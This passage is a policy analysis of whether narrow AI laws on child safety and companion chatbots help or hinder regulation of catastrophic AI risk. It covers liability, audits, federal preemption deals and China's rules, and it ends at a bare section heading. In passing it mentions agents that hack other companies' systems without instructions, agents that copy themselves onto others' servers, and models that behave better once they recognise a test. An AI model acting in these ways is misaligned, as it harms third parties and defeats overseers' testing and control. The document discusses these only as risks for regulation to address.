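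The critics seem right about the faked reports, because the employee deceived the employer and the chatbot was only a tool. AI companies could also easily attack a precedent won on such a claim by showing legislators an obviously unfair result and asking them to narrow the law. The families have stronger claims, since they accuse the product of behaving badly toward its own user. A case about an agent that caused damage nobody asked for would be an even better precedent for catastrophic risk.

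Another objection is that lawsuits could lead companies to focus on avoiding liability instead of on what is actually safe. A company might add a hotline number to every sad conversation because juries would approve, and neglect a danger that has never led to a suit. Wentworth accepted the worry but thought it would be easier to improve liability rules that companies already obeyed than to get companies to obey rules in the first place. Others doubted this, because companies that take liability seriously will also spend heavily on lobbying against extending it.

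Garcia shows the more practical difficulty that the plan needs rulings, and a defendant can pay to avoid one. The legal scholar Marc Galanter pointed out in 1974 that organizations that are often in court can settle cases likely to set precedents against them and fight the ones they expect to win. A funder can look for plaintiffs who want a public judgment, but a grieving family is entitled to change its mind and settle. State attorneys general may hold out longer, although they settle too, as they did with Meta in August 2026.

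Negligence law may help constrain dangerous capabilities even without a landmark ruling. Courts often judge reasonable care partly by what other companies do. If several developers test before each release whether their models can help people build weapons, a developer that skips the test will look careless, and its lawyers will probably warn it of this. Lawsuits over present harms give it more reason to listen.

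### Harm too large to pay for

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can lose. Character.AI's maker filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, after several suits over the deaths of minors and serious revenue problems (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). A company in that position could not pay for the damage from a pandemic, and after the worst catastrophes there might also be no courts left and nobody to sue.

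In an invented example, a company worth $500 billion has an agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $50 million a year. It has little financial reason to spend more than that on preventing the disaster, and the other $950 million of expected harm falls on everyone else.

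*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes that courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents whose causes resemble those of a catastrophe. Punitive damages are payments beyond what the victim lost, meant to punish and deter. Courts would set the amount by the catastrophic risk that the company took. In effect, the company would pay for the possible disaster before it happened, while the company still had money and the courts were still open.

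Suppose the same agent also causes about ten small accidents a year, each costing its victims $2 million. To cover the missing $950 million, a court would have to add $47.50 in punitive damages for every dollar of ordinary damages, or $95 million per accident. The company would then have good reason to find out why its agents repeatedly break into other people's systems.

American law is an obstacle to Weil's proposal. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a condition that Weil would remove. The Supreme Court also warned in 2003 that punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would rarely be constitutional. If the limit were nine times, the company in the example would pay $18 million in punitive damages per accident. Over ten accidents, that would cover less than a fifth of the missing amount. Juries would also have to estimate the probability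 of something that has never happened, and experts disagree enormously about that probability.

Most suits under narrow harm laws would not qualify as near misses. The harm done when a chatbot deepens a teenager's depression is little evidence of the chance of an engineered pandemic. An agent that hacks another company without instructions is much closer to the kind of near miss Weil had in mind.

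Weil also suggested compulsory insurance and strict liability for especially dangerous AI development. An insurer that might have to pay a large claim has a reason to inspect the developer before insuring it, and would need people who know how.

### Who may inspect a chatbot

California's SB 1119 will eventually require large companies to have independent auditors examine how their companion chatbots protect children. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) analyzed the audit provisions as they stood that April. The attorney general would have until January 1, 2028, to write rules on who may audit, how auditors stay independent, and what they must check. Companies would then have 180 days to undergo an audit, so the first reports might not arrive until the end of June 2028. Each report would go to the attorney general in confidence, and the public would get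 a yearly summary.

AB 2023, the companion bill that lawmakers shelved, had similar provisions, but access to the audit results shrank quickly as the bill changed. The April version, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026), let the attorney general share audit reports with researchers or child safety organizations that agreed to keep them confidential. In the June version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed, researchers qualified only if they were studying child safety, and child safety organizations no longer qualified. A biologist who wanted to know whether the same chatbot could help build a weapon would have had no right to see the reports.

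The audits in these bills covered risks to children. Companies also had to stop chatbots from encouraging a child to hurt others, so an auditor might have caught a chatbot that helped a 15-year-old make explosives. But nothing in the bills would have led an auditor to check whether a trained scientist could get expert help with a virus, or whether an agent could copy itself to another company's servers.

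The two kinds of testing also need different versions of the model. A child-safety auditor wants the product as a child would find it, with filters on. Someone testing for a dangerous capability wants the model with its safeguards off, because a thief or a dishonest employee might get hold of that version, and preferably wants it before release. A company could give the child-safety auditor an ordinary teenager's account and refuse the capability tester any access.

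#### Standards for the auditors

Two other California measures, AB 1405 and SB 813, concern the people who check AI systems. AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, set up a state register of AI auditors, a way for the public to report their misconduct, and rules against conflicts of interest. Such rules could apply equally to an audit for cyberattack risk. But they don't give auditors a right to enter any company, so they depend on other laws to require the audits.

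SB 813, as introduced the same year, let the attorney general approve private organizations to certify AI models and products. Developers could volunteer for certification, and those that passed gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. An organization seeking approval had to explain how it would deal with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and models that escape control. Because the bill covered catastrophic risks from the start, it did not depend on expertise transferring from child safety. But if a certifier that needed developers' fees approved a dangerous model, the legal protection could weaken the same liability that Wentworth and Weil hoped to strengthen.

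#### Britain's permission to test

British law makes it a crime to make an AI-generated image of child abuse, so a tester who checked whether a model could produce one risked prosecution if it did. In November 2025 the government proposed letting ministers authorize AI developers and child-protection groups, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to run these tests. It added the change to the bill that became the Crime and Policing Act 2026.

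Legal protection for testers could be useful elsewhere. In Britain, collecting information likely to help a terrorist can be a crime unless the person has a reasonable excuse, which may worry someone testing whether a chatbot gives out bomb-making instructions. But legal protection doesn't let testers demand access to private models. A child-protection group still needs the developer to cooperate. The UK AI Security Institute, which has specialists in weapons and cyberattack, also relies on developers' agreement to examine their unreleased models.

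The EU's AI Office has more authority because it can request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to evaluate systemic risks. This power comes from the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, not from a ban on a particular harm.

| Arrangement | Who inspects | What they may inspect | What could transfer to weapons or loss-of-control testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1119 audits | Independent auditors | A companion chatbot's protections for children | Rules on independence, and practice at getting past filters |
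| AB 1405, as introduced | Registered AI auditors | Whatever another law requires them to audit | The register and conduct rules |
| SB 813, as introduced | Approved private organizations | Models and products that developers submit | Most of it, because it already covered these risks |
| UK testing permission | Authorized developers and child-protection groups | A model's ability to make illegal sexual images | Legal protection for testers |

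#### Weiss's car seat

Danny Weiss, chief advocacy officer of the children's group Common Sense Media, thinks product testing could help with both present harms and dangerous general capabilities. In Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*, Weiss compared a chatbot to a new child's car seat, which the maker must test and nobody may use if it fails to hold the child. Weiss argued that asking developers what harm their products do, and how to prevent it, would help more than just children. Transformer adds that such testing, if broadly applied, could help protect against weapons and loss of control. The original version of California's AB 1064 would have required developers to put their products through a safety audit, and Weiss preferred it to the weaker version that Newsom vetoed.

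The comparison with crash tests holds for the principle that a company should have to show a product is safe before selling it. Once voters accept that principle for a homework assistant, a developer will find it harder to argue that a model able to design viruses needs no test. But a crash test measures a known danger and gives a result anyone can see. Testers of an advanced model may not know which dangers to look for, and the model may behave better because it recognizes the test. They also need secure rooms, specialists and sometimes classified information, none of which a child-safety auditor would normally have.

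Some testing skills apply to both present harms and dangerous capabilities. People who spend months studying how long conversations weaken a chatbot's safeguards learn something relevant to requests for weapons as well as to talk of self-harm. Sonia Livingstone, a psychologist at the London School of Economics, makes a related argument for regulating how companies design products, because rules about process can cover risks nobody has thought of yet. Without naming any particular harm, a law could require a company to keep test records, investigate incidents and fix the problems it finds.

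Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, worries about a patchwork of laws that each target one risk. He would prefer federal audits of frontier developers' safety and security practices, with risks to children as one part. An auditor who already had access to the underlying model could add child-safety tests fairly easily, whereas a child-safety auditor would need new legal powers, new staff and a different version of the model to test whether it would help with weapons.

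## Politics: whether narrow laws lead to broader ones or replace them

Child-safety auditors can start testing for dangerous capabilities only if legislators widen the law. Passing a narrow harm law might make that easier by getting voters and politicians used to regulating AI, or harder if people conclude that the government has already dealt with the problem. Politicians can also trade one kind of law for the other. In the United States, the trade under discussion has been narrow harm laws in exchange for *preemption*, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. Those could include frontier laws such as California's SB 53.

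### Child safety as a stepping stone

The Transformer article in which Danny Weiss compares chatbots with car seats also presents the argument that popular child-protection laws could lead to broader ones, partly because campaigners for both want some of the same things, such as more openness from developers. In one poll the article cites, 90 percent of Americans wanted Congress to put protecting children from AI ahead of growth in the technology industry. Weiss thinks the issue has "caused safety to become a conversation in AI," where people had talked mainly about beating China. The article concedes that some child-safety measures, such as banning emotionally engaging chatbots for children, would do little for anyone else.

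Attention to present AI harms could lead to laws on dangerous capabilities by giving legislators relevant experience. A state senator who has spent a year on a chatbot bill has met the companies' lobbyists, hired someone who understands AI models, and learned whether opposing the industry loses them votes. All of that would help with a bill on AI and biological weapons. But nobody seems to have measured whether legislators who sponsor the first kind of bill go on to sponsor the second.

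Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk and wants an international ban on superintelligent AI until developers can prove it safe, looked for evidence that weak regulations lead to strong ones. His brief review was inconclusive. He could think of some weak rules that were later followed by strong ones and others that were not. Even when a strong rule did follow, a change in public attitudes might have caused both. Dickens also described how weak rules could hinder stronger ones through "regulation fatigue," in which people ask why they need more rules when they already have some.

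Dickens was mostly discussing light frontier laws such as SB 53, and supported them because they weren't competing with any stronger bill. A companion chatbot law is much further from a ban on superintelligence, so there is even more reason to doubt that it would lead to one.

The American states offer a rough test of whether narrow laws lead to broader ones. By September 2026, twelve had companion laws and three had frontier laws, so at least nine had a companion law but no frontier law. In California, Governor Newsom signed the frontier law, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, two weeks before he signed the state's first companion law. New York enacted its companion law in May 2025, and its legislature passed the RAISE Act, its frontier law, the next month, which left little time for the first to influence the second.

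This is weak evidence against the stepping-stone argument, because most of the companion laws are only months old and a state with no large AI developers has less reason to write a frontier law. The same dates are also a problem for the view that a narrow law satisfies the demand for a broad one, since California and New York each passed both kinds within a year.

### The case against narrow fixes

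The best-developed version of the substitute argument is in *AI & Child Safety*, by Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI. Leicht was responding to the news that a teenager had died by suicide after using ChatGPT. In Leicht's account, legislators act on AI at "flashpoints," when an abstract subject suddenly produces a harm that everyone understands. Developers know this, so they offer a narrow fix, such as OpenAI's parental controls and age prediction, in the hope that the pressure will go away.

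Leicht expects such fixes to fail. Children lie about their age, talk their parents into giving them adult accounts, or move to services with fewer safeguards. When Britain's Online Safety Act took effect, downloads of software that hides a user's location rose sharply. But a failed fix can still protect the company, which can say after the next death that its system worked and that the child or the parents got around it. The public then hears less about the problem even though it persists.

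Leicht thought the real issue was how people of any age would cope with persuasive machines that know a great deal about them. AI had not yet become a party issue in Washington, so it was an unusually good time to address this and lay the foundations for federal frontier laws. Leicht leaned toward having legislators set safety goals and license private regulators to work out the details, but admitted not knowing what the final policy should be. The lack of a settled proposal is a practical weakness, because legislators who want to act this session can pass a finished bill on age checks instead.

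Events since then have supported half of the argument. Developers have backed narrow rules, as OpenAI did with SB 1119, but the pressure has continued. California replaced much of its first companion law with a stricter one within a year, other states passed their own companion laws, and eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 in complaints that also covered rogue agents. New deaths and lawsuits kept the subject in the news, which may have hidden any tendency for a law to reduce interest.

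A loss of interest could also take decades to notice. Congress passed a law protecting young children's data online in 1998, but had still not passed a general privacy law covering adults when it turned to chatbots. Protecting children may have removed the most sympathetic victims from the argument for a general law, or such a law might have failed anyway because it would have cost companies far more.

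#### The patchwork

Miles Brundage worries that a patchwork of laws may not fit together well. Transformer adds that separate laws for separate risks could place conflicting demands on developers and leave more gaps between the rules.

People who want less regulation also use the word "patchwork." In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, warns that nearly 100 state chatbot bills could become a patchwork that complicates compliance without protecting children. Ambrose favors parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms.

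Each new state chatbot law strengthens companies' argument for a single federal law that overrides state laws. If Congress words the override broadly, it could invalidate frontier laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act along with the rules on companion apps, even though the frontier laws didn't prompt it. A narrow law can therefore weaken control of dangerous AI even if no one's opinion about catastrophic risk changes.

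#### Ball's view

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, supports a narrow law in Hyperdimensional's *On AI and Children*. It would require large AI companies to verify or detect users' ages, restrict content for minors and offer parental controls. Lawsuits had already pushed OpenAI toward these steps, and a law would hold less careful companies to the same standard. Ball doubts that legislators should go much further. The First Amendment limits how they can regulate conversations, and strict controls would send some children to open-weight models on foreign websites, where parents can't see what they do.

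Ball also knows of no child-safety advocate who had mentioned coding agents, whose general capabilities might soon let a teenager break into a school's network to read the answer keys. One reader replied that if a fifteen-year-old can do that with a consumer product, the network is already in serious trouble, because other attackers could do the same.

If child-safety groups campaigned about coding agents, they would finally be targeting the products in which hacking ability develops. But the obvious law would be an age limit, which would not be enough, for the reasons given in the reader's reply.

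### Experiments on policy support

Psychologists have tested a small-scale version of the stepping-stone argument since the 1960s. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser (1966) asked Californian homeowners to put a large, ugly sign about careful driving in their front yards. Among homeowners nobody had approached before, 17 percent agreed. Among those asked two weeks earlier to display a tiny sign about safe driving, 76 percent agreed. Even an earlier request to sign a petition on a different subject, keeping California beautiful, raised the figure to about 47 percent.

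The homeowner experiment is limited evidence that a law on companion chatbots would prepare legislators for almost any other law on AI. Each group contained only about two dozen people. Arthur Beaman and colleagues (1983) later combined the results of many such experiments and found mixed effects, sometimes in the opposite direction. Dickens considers this the most rigorous research on the question. Legislators also face lobbying, which the homeowners did not, and the opponents of a second AI bill may be better organized than those of the first.

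David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein (2019) found the opposite effect in climate policy. In six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking, they measured support for a carbon tax. Support was lower among participants who also heard about a *nudge*, a mild measure that would sign households up for green electricity unless they opted out, although the tax would have cut emissions far more. They suggest that the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem without much cost. Disclosing how little the nudge would achieve and making the tax seem less expensive eliminated the effect without reducing support for the nudge.

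This applies best when the weak and strong measures address the same worry. A company that offers parental controls while legislators debate a strict duty to protect children is much like someone who offers a nudge instead of a tax. A law on companion chatbots and a law on frontier models are less alike, since few people would expect a limit on chatbot sessions to stop someone from growing a virus. Voters who think of "AI safety" as a single subject might still feel that the government had handled it. The experiments suggest an easy precaution: supporters of a narrow law could say plainly what it won't do.

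Research on the order in which governments adopt climate policies is more encouraging. Michael Pahle and colleagues (2018) studied Germany and California and argued that early policies can remove the obstacles to stricter ones. Subsidies for renewable power, for example, helped make it cheaper and created companies that wanted more climate policy. Few narrow AI laws work this way. Laws that require age checks create business for the companies that sell them, and those companies will want more age checks. Laws that require audits come closer, because an audit firm could sell tests for dangerous capabilities too. The climate research relies on case studies, so it can't rule out that Germany and California would have adopted strict policies anyway.

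Only one of these studies deals with AI. In it, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of human extinction distracts people from present harms such as bias. In three experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them more than catastrophe did.

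The argument that narrow laws replace broader ones assumes that attention to present harms distracts people from future dangers. This also seems less likely if people can worry more about one without worrying less about the other. But Hoes and Gilardi measured what people thought after reading headlines, and didn't test whether people still want a second law once the first has passed. Legislative committees also have limited time, even if voters are concerned about both kinds of harm.

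### From the moratorium to the trade

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas promoted a Senate version that tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee then agreed on a five-year version that exempted laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses, provided those laws didn't place an undue burden on AI. Blackburn abandoned the agreement a day later because its protections seemed too weak to her. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

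The Senate's vote to remove the moratorium on state AI laws is the best evidence that concern about present harms can protect society's power to control dangerous AI. The public debate was largely about children, musicians and states' rights, but the moratorium would also have blocked or penalized the RAISE Act and SB 53, which California enacted three months after the vote. The tally overstates opposition to the moratorium, because even Cruz voted for removal once the agreement had collapsed.

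Supporters of preemption adjusted their plans. In December 2025, after another attempt in Congress had failed, President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to prepare a preemption proposal that would not override state child-safety laws. The order included no such exemption for frontier laws. An exemption like this could split the coalition that defeated the moratorium, because people concerned only with child safety would have less reason to object, and frontier laws would then need other supporters.

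#### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would override for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. It would not override state laws on how people use or deploy the models.

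Most companion and deepfake laws would therefore survive, while states would lose authority over the stage at which general capabilities arise. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. In their place, the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, which it defines using SB 53's thresholds for casualties and damage. Penalties could reach $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could enforce the new standards.

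Someone worried mainly about catastrophe might accept that bargain, because it replaces state frontier rules with federal ones. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the bill turned the present minimum standard into a maximum, so states could not respond to new harms. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the bill's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but still opposed preempting state laws, partly because states had done far more on child safety and consumer protection.

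#### Blackburn and the White House

A few days later, Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (2026) reported negotiations over a different bargain and concluded that the Obernolte-Trahan draft was unlikely to be Congress's main AI bill. According to The Next Web's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (2026), Congress would block state AI regulation for three years. In exchange, the White House would support age verification, the NO FAKES Act (which protects people's voices and likenesses from AI copies) and the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). The Senate's version of KOSA would impose a *duty of care* on online platforms, a legal obligation to design their products with children's safety in mind.

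Senator Blackburn, who had ended the 2025 moratorium, led the talks. Blackburn's spokesperson said the package was not a "blanket pre-emption of all laws regulating AI or child safety." It is unclear how much the package would have affected frontier laws. IAPP's *The plan to trade kids safety rules for AI preemption* notes that it would have let Blackburn's office claim progress on children, creators and communities, three of the senator's four AI priorities. The fourth was AI models' alleged censorship of conservative opinions. Catastrophic risk was not one of the four, so Blackburn had little reason to hold out for a federal replacement for SB 53.

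Meta's behavior suggests how much the industry valued preemption. The Nexus of Privacy's *KOSA, the KIDS Act, AI, Bad Internet Bills, and a potential giveaway* quotes Fight for the Future, a campaign group that opposes KOSA, as saying that Meta dropped its own opposition to the bill after reports of the package. The package also included an app store bill that Meta had lobbied for, so preemption may not have been its only reason.

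The bargain had opponents on several sides. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, thought preemption on these terms would be a "Pyrrhic victory" because it would sacrifice free speech online. ITIF's *Congress Should Divide and Conquer on AI, Deepfakes, and Children's Safety* (2026) said Congress should handle the subjects separately. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported resistance from lawmakers, advocates and officials within the administration. Congress doesn't appear to have passed the package by early December 2026.

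### Child safety and the frontier bill in Congress

On June 29 the House passed its own package, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117, eleven votes more than the two-thirds majority required under the fast-track procedure. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that the bill would make chatbots disclose that they are AI, restrict disappearing messages for minors, and require age checks for online pornography. The bill would not preempt state AI laws, and supporters said states could still adopt stronger protections for children, but a bipartisan group of 44 state attorneys general feared it would limit their power to enforce such protections.

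The KIDS Act includes a version of KOSA without the duty of care. Senator Maria Cantwell called it "bad legislation with a good title." The *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026), from the senators who wrote KOSA, called the House bill a "pale imitation" of holding technology companies accountable. Their fear closely resembles Leicht's, except that the stronger law they wanted to save was also about children. This case is also the closest to the carbon-tax experiments, because both bills claim to solve the same problem and one costs the industry much less.

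The GUARD Act goes much further on chatbots. It would bar companies from providing AI companions to minors and impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexual conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), a release from its sponsor's office. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil liberties groups consider its wording too broad.

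#### The cancelled markup

While these bills advanced, Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, was negotiating a frontier bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. As described in a Reuters account that Stan relays, the draft goes further than any American frontier law. It would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and it would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe. The company could challenge that decision in federal court.

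Cruz had scheduled, for before the August recess, a *markup*, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it, but he cancelled it, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. On August 5 a Senate committee unanimously sent KOSA to the full Senate, according to CT Mirror's *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (2026). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* lists KOSA among four child-safety measures that advanced that day, some aimed at chatbots.

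This is the clearest known case of child safety taking time from a frontier bill, though the lost time probably didn't determine the bill's fate. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, Semafor's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) described objections from Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, and a dispute over how far the bill should go. By September 29 the talks had stopped. Cruz told Semafor, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026), that the two parties still had no agreement and that any markup would have to wait until after the November election. An earlier markup might have forced the senators to settle these disagreements or might only have exposed them sooner.

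The Senate draft also provides a little support for the stepping-stone argument. Its central idea is a duty of care, which senators had spent years defending in KOSA, a child-safety bill. They may have found it easier to propose for biological weapons because they already knew how to argue for it. But a duty of care is also a basic part of negligence law, so the drafters didn't need to learn it from KOSA.

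| Federal proposal | Subject | Furthest known step by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| KIDS Act | Children online, including chatbot notices | Passed the House in June |
| GUARD Act | AI companions for minors | Unanimous Senate committee vote in April |
| KOSA, Senate version | Platforms' duty of care toward children | Unanimous Senate committee vote in August |
| SAFE KIDS Act | Chatbot safety, privacy and parental tools | Introduced in the Senate in June |
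| S. 1837, the DEFIANCE Act | Lawsuits over sexual deepfakes | Passed the Senate in January |
| Great American AI Act | Frontier rules, with preemption | Discussion draft in June |
| Cruz-Klobuchar-Thune talks | Frontier rules, with preemption | No published text, and talks stalled in September |

The narrow bills have gone further than the frontier bills, but none of those in the table appears to have become law, so it is too early to say whether federal child-safety laws have increased or used up support for anything else. The table does show that it is much easier to get a unanimous vote on protecting children than agreement on who should test a model.

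Where Congress has passed narrow laws, they have mostly led to proposals for closely related ones. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made platforms remove sexual deepfakes, and the DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue over them. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, describes a similar sequence. A 2022 law stopped companies from forcing victims of sexual assault into private arbitration. According to a law professor who testified to senators in November, the gaming platform Roblox argues that this law doesn't cover online conduct. Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin have proposed a law that would cover harm to minors online. A proposed amendment to the annual defense bill included another of their bills, on lawsuits over child exploitation.

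Each of these proposals fills a gap that victims or their lawyers found in the previous law. The same process might eventually lead to a law on AI agents, if agents injure enough people whom existing laws don't protect. It is much less likely to produce a law against a catastrophe that hasn't happened, because there are no victims yet whose failed court cases would reveal a gap.

### Shared campaigns and the charge of smuggling

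Several organizations work on both present AI harms and dangerous general capabilities. The Future of Life Institute, best known for its 2023 open letter asking developers to pause training the most powerful models, has also written a template child-safety bill and joined a campaign against deepfakes. Encode began as a student group opposing the use of algorithms to decide who stays in jail before trial, and later co-sponsored SB 53. ControlAI, a British group, campaigned against deepfakes before asking politicians to support binding rules on superintelligence.

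The histories of Encode and ControlAI suggest that campaigners can use the skills and contacts they gain working on present harms to campaign on catastrophic ones, even if laws on present harms don't cause laws on catastrophic ones. These histories don't show that the early campaigns were necessary. An organization that already feared superintelligence might have reached the same politicians sooner by asking them about it directly.

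These alliances also depend on the issue. Child-safety and frontier groups could both oppose the 2025 moratorium because both wanted states to keep their powers. They have less in common when a developer offers something for children alone. Common Sense Media worked with OpenAI on a California ballot initiative about children and AI. Ball thought its wording might accidentally cover start-ups that make coding agents for businesses. That would have been a kind of spillover, but those companies would have had good reason to ask for an exemption, as makers of business chatbots have done elsewhere.

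Opponents of regulation sometimes accuse campaigners of using children as a pretext for rules they want for other reasons. Ball makes a restrained version of this charge, arguing that some political actors exploit confusion about AI and children for their own ends, and that some of them see child safety as a useful entry point for a broader war against AI. Ambrose similarly warns against moral panic and says that lawmakers reflexively respond to every new technology by trying to protect children.

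Weiss in effect answers that there is no hidden agenda. Common Sense Media wants tests because it wants children to be safe, and if the attention also helps with other dangers, "that's no bad thing." The parents who sued Character.AI and OpenAI had their own reasons. The enacted companion laws also contain little that could serve a hidden agenda, since they leave developers free to train whatever they like.

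The charge is stronger against a campaigner who supports a child-safety bill only because it might slow AI. Such a person has no reason to care whether the bill protects children, and may push for wording that protects them less. If parents' groups found out, they might stop cooperating with the campaigner on bills where their interests do overlap. A group like the Future of Life Institute avoids most of this risk by campaigning for both causes under its own name.

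Supporters of regulation can make the same accusation against its opponents. MediaPost's *The KIDS Act Isn't Child Safety, But A Political Escape Hatch* (2026) argues that the House bill serves large technology companies. The proposed White House bargain would have paired KOSA with a three-year block on state regulation, going further than any companion law in attaching an unrelated AI policy to children's safety. Its negotiators described the exchange fairly openly, so "smuggling" is probably the wrong word for that too.

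## Comparisons: China's AI rules, nuclear tests, ozone and supersonic flight

Most American and European laws against specific AI harms are less than two years old, so nobody knows what they will do to the technology over a decade. China's rules go back a little further, and rules on nuclear tests, ozone-depleting chemicals and supersonic flight have had decades to take effect. Each targeted a particular harm and could also have limited something broader.

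| Rule | Main harm | Trigger | What stayed lawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's AI content and chatbot rules, 2023–2026 | Fake media, forbidden content, emotional dependence | Offering a service to the public in mainland China | Research, in-house use, products for users abroad |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Radioactive fallout | A nuclear explosion in the air, in space or under water | Underground explosions whose debris stays inside the country |
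| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Damage to the ozone layer | Producing or consuming listed gases | Other gases, including some that warm the climate |
| US supersonic ban, 1973 | Sonic booms | A civil aircraft flying faster than sound over the country | Slower flights, fast flights over the ocean, military flights |

### China's AI rules

China regulated deepfakes earlier than most countries. Since January 2023, services that generate or alter images, audio or video have had to verify users' identities and label output that could mislead the public. They must also tell users to get consent from anyone whose face or voice they edit. Broader rules on generative AI followed in August 2023. Providers must use lawful sources of training data and keep forbidden political content out of their output. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must pass a security assessment and register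 with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A labeling rule for AI-generated text, images, audio and video took effect in September 2025.

IAPP's *China's new AI rules* notes that the earlier regulations gave little guidance on chatbots that imitate people. Five agencies issued rules for these chatbots on April 10, 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, and the rules took effect on July 15. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists users' emotional dependence among the risks that prompted them. A December 2025 draft of the rules would have made chatbots remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

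Some of these requirements affect the model as well as the product built on it. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers must reject a source of training text if more than 5 percent of it is illegal or harmful. They must also test the finished model with hundreds of questions it should refuse and hundreds it should answer. The model has to refuse at least 95 percent of the first group and no more than 5 percent of the second, so a developer can't pass with a model that refuses everything.

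The changes seem to affect what a model will discuss much more than what it can do. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, to answer questions on subjects that China censors. Perplexity reported that the model's scores on mathematics and reasoning hardly changed.

The trigger also leaves much of AI development uncovered. The 2023 rules on generative AI exempt organizations that develop or use it without offering it to the public in mainland China. The draft rules on human-like chatbots likewise excluded in-house use and products for overseas users, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. A developer waiting for permission to launch a chatbot can keep training the model behind it. Baidu, for example, presented its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but didn't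 open it to the general public until the end of August, after regulators approved it. The delay of more than five months didn't stop Baidu from improving the model.

Ethics committees required by a newer rule could delay research even before there is any product. Latham & Watkins report that measures issued in March 2026 require organizations to set up these committees if their AI work may pose ethical risks. Some high-risk work that affects people's behavior, emotions or health also needs an expert review. There is no public evidence yet that a committee has delayed a leading model.

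#### Separating the rules from the chip controls

As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the strongest American models. Early in the year, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap varying between four and fourteen months. If strict content rules seriously damaged general capability, Chinese developers would probably be much further behind.

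The rules might still explain part of the gap, but American export controls are a more likely cause. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, though it has changed the limits several times. The controls and China's generative AI rules began within a year of each other, so we can't separate their effects by timing alone.

The evidence suggests that chips matter more than content rules. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance in the AI supercomputers it tracked, and China 15 percent. Chinese models have also trailed in programming and mathematics, where censors forbid very little, even though content rules should do most of their damage on politically sensitive subjects.

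The controls did not necessarily cause the whole gap. Chinese language models were already behind before October 2022, and American companies have had more money to spend. The controls also left substitutes available. Nvidia designed a chip called the H800 to comply with the first version of the controls, and DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model. The United States restricted the H800 in October 2023, but by then Chinese companies had bought many.

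### Underground nuclear tests

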